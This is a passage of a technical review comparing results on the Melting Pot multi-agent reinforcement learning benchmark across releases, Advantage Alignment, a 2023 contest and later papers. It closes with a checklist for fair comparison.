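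No published experiment separates these causes. That would take an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and leave everything else unchanged. Training all three algorithms with and without PopArt on the original 21 games, with three runs each, would take 3 × 2 × 21 × 3 = 378 training runs. Recalculating the 2022 averages using only games that were also in the 2021 release would take much less computation. If OPRE moved up, the new games would be part of the reason for its low rank. The natural place to start is the evaluation notebook for viewing the 2022 results, which Leibo and colleagues link to in the Melting Pot repository.

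### Failures that recurred

The agents failed in the same kinds of games as before. Agapiou and colleagues report scores very close to random in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag, which together make up 11 of the 49 games.

These failures are more convincing than the ranking because they recurred despite so many changes. The cooking games went from two kitchens to seven, and the agents failed across all seven, so the 2021 agents probably didn't fail only because of an awkward map or an unlucky run.

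The eight-player Running with Scissors test should have become easier in 2022, because a single focal agent now joins seven bots and every win counts towards the score. In 2021, three of a focal agent's seven possible partners were also focal agents, and encounters with them added nothing to the group's score. In three of the 2022 scenarios, all seven bots make the same choice, so the agent only has to notice that choice and collect the item that beats it.

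It is also unsurprising that PopArt didn't help in Capture the Flag or the cooking games, since untrained agents there earn almost no reward for it to rescale.

In most other games, the agents scored above random but left plenty of room for improvement.

### Shared reward in the two releases

Leibo and colleagues concluded in 2021 that maximizing collective reward often produces agents that are less robust in new social situations. In the 2022 results, prosocial agents again did worse on average than self-interested ones, although Agapiou and colleagues call the picture "nuanced".

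The Clean Up result also held. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. However, the 2022 release has no prosocial V-MPO, which had by far the best self-play score in 2021, so we still don't know whether that lead came from the algorithm or from one lucky run.

In 2022, prosocial agents also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, *Commons Harvest: Open* and *Commons Harvest: Partnership*. The 2021 returns show that only part of this result is new.

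In *Commons Harvest: Open*, two prosocial agents were already ahead in 2021. Across the two scenarios with bots, prosocial V-MPO averaged a normalized score of 0.89 and prosocial OPRE averaged 0.75. No self-interested agent averaged more than 0.71, and prosocial A3C averaged only 0.33. In *Partnership*, the 2021 results were mixed. A prosocial agent had the highest return in three scenarios, but prosocial agents got almost no reward among twelve good partners.

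The main reversal is in the two matrix games, Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In 2021, prosocial A3C and prosocial OPRE both earned less than their self-interested versions in eight of the nine scenarios with bots for these games.

### How much the Stag Hunt result depends on the set-up

Stag Hunt was one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues used to illustrate how prosocial agents overfit to cooperative partners. A year later it was one of the games where prosocial agents did best. Many things changed in between:

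| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the game | Eight players | Eight players and two players |
| Scenarios with bots | 3 | 8 and 10 |
| Scenarios where focal agents are the majority | None | 2, both with eight players |
| Scenarios where hare is the best choice throughout | 1 of 3 | 2 of 18 |
| Who leaves after an encounter | The loser | Both players |
| Items at the start | None | One of each kind |
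| Prosocial agents with PopArt | V-MPO only | All |
| Tuning | None | Limited, on some games |
| Training runs | 1 | 3 |

The new scenarios reward cooperation more. In ten of the 18, an agent can do well by always playing stag, because its partners always play stag, copy its last choice, or play stag until the agent plays hare. Against a bot that switches permanently to hare after the agent plays hare once, always playing stag earns 4 per encounter, compared with 2 for always playing hare.

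Cooperation can pay even when some of the bots never cooperate. In one new scenario, five focal agents share the map with three bots that always play hare. If the focal agents all play stag and meet partners at random, four of the seven possible partners are also stag players. Ignoring the starting items, the expected reward per encounter is

$$\frac{4}{7} \times 4 + \frac{3}{7} \times 0 \approx 2.29$$

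A hare player gets 2 whoever it meets, so the stag players earn slightly more, even without avoiding anyone. A lone stag player among seven hare players, as in the 2021 scenario, gets nothing.

But the mix of scenarios can't be the whole explanation. In 2021, prosocial agents did worse than self-interested ones even when the bots were willing to play stag, so more scenarios with such bots wouldn't have helped them. The agents or the rules must also have changed in a way that affected the results.

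The removal rule is one candidate. Now that both players leave, a slightly less cooperative player no longer gets extra encounters.

The two-player versions may also make shared reward easier to learn from. Each encounter involves two players, so an agent in an eight-player game takes part in only about a quarter of the encounters that affect its reward. In a two-player game, it takes part in all of them and can't leave the work of finding partners to somebody else.

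Two-player games also make defection less profitable if the partner retaliates. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, a visitor could exploit seven bots in turn before they all retaliated. With a single partner, it can do this only once. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last choice, an agent that always cooperates earns 10 × 3 = 30 over ten encounters under the 2022 payoffs, leaving out the starting items. An agent that always defects earns 5 the first time and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A prosocial agent can therefore outscore a defector here by always cooperating, without having to work out its partner's strategy.

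PopArt, tuning and chance could also have caused the difference. The 2021 claim that prosocial agents overfit in Stag Hunt may well be correct for the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained, but it doesn't hold for shared reward in Stag Hunt generally, because the result changed when the set-up did.

### Chance variation

The 2021 results come from one training run per game, so they don't show how much scores vary by chance from one run to the next. Testing the same agents in more episodes would measure their scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show how another group trained the same way would score.

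A change in the ranking is weak evidence of a real change in performance when the algorithms' original scores were so close. If all three were equally good, each would come first in about a third of repeats, so a repeat would be more likely to produce a different winner than the same one.

Three runs allow only a rough estimate. If scores in a game have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and each of two algorithms has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is

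$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $n = 3$ runs per algorithm, the standard error of the difference between two algorithms' mean scores is $0.82s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. A standard t-test on six runs requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or $2.3s$, for significance at the 5% level. If $s$ is 0.15 in one game, the two means would have to differ by about 0.34 before we could be reasonably confident that one algorithm was better in that game.

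The average across the whole suite is much more reliable because luck in different games tends to cancel out. With the same assumed variation of 0.15, independent games and equal weights, the difference between two algorithms' averages has these standard errors:

| Release | Games × runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21 × 1 | 0.046 |
| 2022 | 49 × 3 | 0.017 |

V-MPO's lead over A3C in 2021 was 0.05, about one standard error, so it could easily have been luck. A lead of the same size in 2022 would be almost three standard errors. The 0.15 is only an illustration, but the 2022 average is about 2.6 times as precise whatever the variation between runs.

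More runs don't remove a bias that affects every run, though. If OPRE's learning rate was poor, it was poor in all three runs. The 2022 ranking is therefore better evidence about these implementations than about the algorithms in general.

### Test scores during training

Agapiou and colleagues also published learning curves for 49 games. They saved copies of the agents at intervals during training and tested each copy in every scenario. For each game, one plot shows the return the agents earned with each other, and the others show what the same agents earned with the bots.

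The curves show the mean reward per episode and its standard deviation, "averaged over 3 independent runs". Taken literally, this standard deviation measures how much episodes typically vary within a run, which can be much less than the variation between runs. If three runs had mean returns of 5, 20 and 35, each with a standard deviation of 3 between episodes, the averaged standard deviation would be 3, but the standard deviation of the three means would be 15. A narrow band around a curve therefore doesn't prove that the runs had similar returns.

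The curves can still help show when a weakness appeared. If the return with familiar partners keeps rising while the return with bots peaks and then falls, the agents probably became too specialized to each other or forgot a skill. If the return with bots never rises, they probably never learned the skill. In *Territory: Rooms*, for instance, the curves could help show whether peaceful agents had lost the ability to defend themselves or had never had it.

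If a researcher stopped training at such a peak and reported that score, they would be using the test scenarios to choose the agents, so the score would no longer be a fair measure of how the agents perform with strangers. To choose a stopping point fairly, the researcher would need a separate set of bots that don't appear in the test.

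## Comparing a new algorithm with the published baselines

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compares a new algorithm with the published Melting Pot baselines on *Commons Harvest: Open*, an orchard game in which apples grow back only if players leave other apples nearby. The new agent averaged 1.63 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.94 for the best of the 2022 baselines. The lead is large, but the new agent also had a different network, different training partners and a more favourable selection of runs.

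### How Advantage Alignment works

Self-interested agents often learn to defect in social dilemmas, and agents trained on shared reward often let defectors exploit them. Advantage Alignment tries to avoid both problems by making an agent's treatment of others depend on what has happened so far in the episode. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to act partly to influence what its co-players learn. LOLA, an earlier opponent-shaping method, simulates a co-player's next learning step. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update amounts to multiplying the two players' advantages, and Advantage Alignment does this multiplication directly.

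As in A3C, an agent's advantage measures how much better things turned out than its critic had predicted. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage of agent $i$ at step $t$ with

$$A_t^{i*} = A_t^i + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^i\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A_t^j$$

The bracket is a running total of the agent's own earlier advantages, which is positive if the episode has gone better than expected and negative if it has gone worse. The last sum measures how good the current action is for the co-players, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term. When the total is positive, the term makes actions that benefit co-players more likely and actions that harm them less likely. When it is negative, the effect reverses.

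Suppose taking the last apple in a patch has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and −0.4 for its only co-player, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the running total is 2, the modified advantage is 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 × (−0.4), or about −0.29, so the agent becomes less likely to take the apple. If the running total is −2, the modified advantage is about 1.29, so taking the apple is reinforced more strongly than it would be for an ordinary selfish learner, which would use 0.5.

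In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to play something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In a small version of Coins, they cooperated with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors couldn't exploit them.

The rule is less precise with more than two players. The running total doesn't record which co-player was responsible for a bad episode, and the last sum combines all the co-players. If one of seven players strips the orchard, the extra term gives an agent as much credit for harming any of the other five as for harming the culprit.

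For Melting Pot, Duque and colleagues put the modified advantage into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy gains from any one update. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\left\{r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right\}$$

For example, if $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20, raising its probability above 0.22 does not increase the objective further. The algorithm needs the co-players' rewards during training to estimate their advantages, but at test time the agent needs only its own observations.

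### Scores on Commons Harvest: Open

The 2022 version of the game has seven players and six patches of apples. In the tests, two greedy bots join five copies of the agent. Duque and colleagues trained the Advantage Alignment and PPO agents themselves and compared them with the 2022 baselines.

| Agent | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
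| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, summed reward | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ACB | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| V-MPO | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| OPRE | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Prosocial ACB | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Exploiter | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores don't match the scale described in the caption, where 0 is the random agent's return and 1 is the exploiter's, because the exploiter scores 0.91 and 0.76. No agent in the table scores exactly 1, so the return used as the top of the scale must come from outside the table.

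The random agent scores 0 in both scenarios, so we can convert the scores to another scale by division. Advantage Alignment averages 1.95 if the exploiter's score is set to 1, as the caption says, and 1.72 if the best baseline in each scenario is set to 1. The order of the agents within a scenario is the same on every scale, so the mislabelling doesn't affect the main result. However, the 1.63 isn't comparable with normalized scores from other papers.

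Duque and colleagues also looked at what the agents did, and their behaviour depended on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eat apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Stay at one patch, harvest with moderate restraint and shoot anyone who approaches |
| 2 | Move between patches and eat only some of the apples in each |

The guards earned the score of 1.63. The agents with $\beta = 2$ had the highest group return, but they could be exploited by greedy players and did badly in the test scenarios. Prosocial agents had the same weakness in the 2021 version of the game. The guards do roughly what Leibo and colleagues recommended for that version.

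The visitors in these two scenarios are greedy, so we can't tell whether the guards would also shoot a harmless visitor. That would matter in a game like *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, where some of the bots make good partners.

### Shared reward in the same table

Training on everyone's reward lowered PPO's average from 0.94 to 0.39 and OPRE's from 0.81 to 0.52, but raised ACB's from 0.83 to 0.94. In the 2021 version of the game, shared reward instead helped OPRE and hurt A3C, the forerunner of ACB, on average. The effect of shared reward in this game evidently depends on training details or varies a lot between runs.

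The PPO agents trained on the sum of all players' rewards instead of the average. With seven players, the sum is seven times the average, so settings that work well for individual rewards could work poorly. The larger rewards can't explain OPRE's drop, because the OPRE baseline used the average reward and PopArt.

Credit assignment is another likely obstacle. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) compared agents trained on summed reward with Advantage Alignment agents in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate damage. With more than two agents, those trained on summed reward failed to find the best outcome for the group, while Advantage Alignment agents consistently found it with up to ten.

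### Other possible sources of the lead

Duque and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds and reported the best one, which they evaluated 100 times. The 2022 baselines come from three runs per algorithm, apparently without selecting the best. If scores across runs are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the best of ten runs will on average be about $1.54s$ above the mean.

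Selection alone would produce the whole 0.69 lead over prosocial ACB only if $s$ were about 0.45. That is a very large spread, so selection probably explains only part of the lead. Evaluating the chosen agent 100 times doesn't reduce the selection bias.

Duque and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ with ten seeds each and found that $\beta = 1$ had the best test performance. They may have used the test scores to pick both the seed and the value of $\beta$. If so, the reported agent is the best of 30 runs, chosen by its performance against the test bots.

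The new agent also uses a different network, a three-layer transformer instead of the baselines' LSTM. The transformer can refer back to individual recent observations. A better memory could plausibly help an agent track which patches are nearly empty and who has been raiding them.

The training partners may matter even more. In each round of training, five copies of the current agent played with two older versions of it, matching the test's split of five focal agents and two unfamiliar agents. The 2022 baselines trained only with the current versions of their partners. Older versions of an agent can be greedier or clumsier than the current one, so the new agent probably had more practice with players that behaved differently from it.

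Plain PPO is the best control, because Advantage Alignment is PPO with one extra term. PPO averaged 0.94, no better than prosocial ACB. If the PPO agents had the same network, partners and selection of seeds as the Advantage Alignment agents, these factors helped little by themselves and most of the lead comes from the extra term. Otherwise, differences in these factors could explain some of the lead over PPO, as they could for the published baselines.

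The InvestESG experiments show how hard it can be to make such a control fair. Self-play made training more stable for Advantage Alignment but hurt PPO. The researchers therefore compared the best version of each, which is reasonable but means the two methods differ in more than one respect.

The result is good evidence that this agent was much better than the baselines in two resident scenarios of one game. It is weaker evidence about Advantage Alignment as a method, and it provides no evidence about visitor scenarios.

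### How contest entries beat the baselines

The 2023 contest compared many more approaches with the 2022 baselines. It used four games: *Clean Up*, *Territory: Rooms*, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which players plant and eat berries of different colours. Trivedi and colleagues report that 8 of the 23 teams in the final scored above the best baseline on 51 held-out scenarios.

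Some of the winning team's hand-written rules solve problems that the baselines failed to solve by learning. In Clean Up, the agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the rest harvest apples. The cleaners switch to eating if they see enough other players in the water. These rules let identical copies divide the work based on where they stand, which the copies of prosocial V-MPO evidently couldn't do in 2021.

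Other rules exploited the contest's scoring. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing, and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as a bot. They could then cooperate with each other and attack everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect the items for defecting.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, especially if the teams used hand-written rules. They describe one episode of Territory: Rooms in which two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared its territory. This did not lower the team's rank, because the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns.

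Learning methods also beat the baselines. One of the top six teams used actor-critic algorithms with PopArt, much like ACB, but adjusted the rewards for each game and trained its agents in stages of increasing difficulty. It also found that PopArt worked better with a lower learning rate than the one in the 2022 report. These results support Agapiou and colleagues' warning that they hadn't aimed for the best attainable scores, since a team could beat ACB with a similar algorithm by putting more work into each game.

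The contestants had help that the baselines didn't. They could use 22 public scenarios however they liked while developing their agents, and for ten days they could revise their entries after seeing scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios also resembled the public ones more than they had intended. Even so, 15 of the 23 teams didn't beat the best baseline.

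A team can also average above 1.0 without doing well in every game, because normalized scores have no upper limit. For example, a team that scores 3.0 in one game and 0.5 in each of the other three averages 1.125, even though it scores below the best baseline in those three. The top two teams did excel in a few games and do very badly in others. The organizers concluded that they should have ranked teams by their results in each game.

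Tešić and colleagues found in a 2025 reanalysis that the top entries did especially well where the test didn't call for social abilities. They report the same pattern in several entries that had learned their behaviour, not only in those that used hand-written rules.

The reanalysis's estimates of particular abilities are less reliable. It used only labels associated with lower scores, and for several entries the labels predicted the scores poorly. In the contest report's analysis, the most useful features for predicting a score were whether the entry was a visitor and whether the game was Clean Up or Territory: Rooms. Because the reanalysis doesn't account for differences between games, an entry that seems to lack an ability may just be bad at the games in which the label for that ability is common.

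### Later methods tested on Melting Pot

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on a large language model in many more scenarios than Duque and colleagues did. Their 30 official scenarios came from four environments: a cooking game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two-player and eight-player versions of Running with Scissors. They also used a published baseline, OPRE's scores from the 2022 report, and trained PPO agents themselves. Their agent beat both OPRE and PPO in three of the four environments.

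The agent writes down guesses about a co-player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. A guess has a value $V$, which changes after every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. Four correct predictions in a row raise the value from 0 to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One mistake then lowers it to 0.23, so the agent can quickly drop a guess if its opponent changes strategy.

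The baselines failed to learn this kind of adaptation in Running with Scissors. But the agent had an easier task, because it received a text description of its surroundings instead of pixels and an ordinary program handled its navigation. The baselines had to learn to see and move as well as to respond to others. Cross and colleagues also ran only five episodes per scenario. Their results show that a language model can adapt in this way, but not that it would beat a trained agent with the same inputs.

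Most of the newer papers don't compare their methods with the original baselines. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) chose one test scenario from each of six games and compared their method, MRDG, with three others designed for unfamiliar partners. MRDG had the highest average in all six.

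Its return in Clean Up was 233, which is hard to judge without a baseline from the same scenario and release. In the 2021 results, 233 would be well below the best baseline's 380.3 in scenario 0, where the bots clean, but about eight times the best baseline's 28.4 in scenario 1, where they never clean.

The comparison is more useful as evidence about training partners. RPM, which stores policies of varying quality during training and has agents play with them, came second in every game. MRDG also keeps a varied pool of policies, and removing the pool cut its return in Stag Hunt from 14.6 to 7.9. These results make it more plausible that the older versions in Duque and colleagues' training group contributed to their agent's success.

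In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a two-player version of *Coop Mining*, another Melting Pot game. When its partner is out of sight, the agent keeps estimating where the partner is and what it will do. With three official Melting Pot bots as partners, it averaged 213.5, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two recent methods that train with artificially generated partners. The comparison doesn't include A3C, V-MPO or OPRE, and Yang and colleagues caution against comparing the result across benchmarks.

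Normalized results can be even harder to compare with published ones when the table omits the original baselines. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports 100% for one version of its method and 0% for COMA, a weaker method, in all three Melting Pot games it highlights. A score of 100% means only that no other method in the table did better. In a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, ordinary PPO with independent learners also got 100%.

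Some papers use Melting Pot's game worlds but give the players a new task. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four players in Commons Harvest: Partnership each try to collect at least one apple without ever being shot, and two players in Territory: Rooms race to make the first claim. These scores can't be compared with the baselines because the agents are pursuing different goals.

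*OpenSocialJax*, the 2026 benchmark for language models, changes the rules of Commons Harvest and Clean Up in each episode, and the players must discover them. It tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five. Every team eventually used up the apples in the Commons Harvest variant. This suggests the underlying dilemma is still difficult for capable models, but the players also had to work out the hidden rules, and the test had no Melting Pot bots.

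None of these papers tests a method on the whole suite, so they don't show how much of it current methods could solve.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Fix the test in advance.** Name the release, the games and the scenario numbers before training, and include both resident and visitor scenarios.
2. **Retrain at least one baseline.** Give it the same network, amount of training and training partners as the new method, and use its published score to check that the retrained version works. This needn't be very expensive. Duque and colleagues' Melting Pot experiments took 24 hours on one GPU, and the contest organizers found no significant loss in performance when they shrank the agents' images from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11.
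3. **Switch off the new component.** For Advantage Alignment, setting $\beta$ to 0 leaves ordinary PPO with everything else unchanged.
4. **Keep the test bots out of every choice.** Use separate bots to choose settings, seeds and stopping points.
5. **Report all the runs.** Give the mean and the spread. If the headline figure is the best of ten runs, give the best of ten for the baselines too.
6. **Publish the raw returns.** Include the random agent and the exploiter, and state which returns stand for 0 and 1.
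7. **Show each game separately.** An average can hide a method that wins by a wide margin in one game and loses in the rest.
8. **Report who earned the reward.** Give the bots' returns and each focal player's return next to the focal average. In one Commons Harvest experiment in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a single agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples, so the best group total in the game came from a near-monopoly.
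9. **List any extra help.** This includes text descriptions, programmed navigation, hand-written rewards, access to co-players' rewards in training, and practice with the suite's bots.
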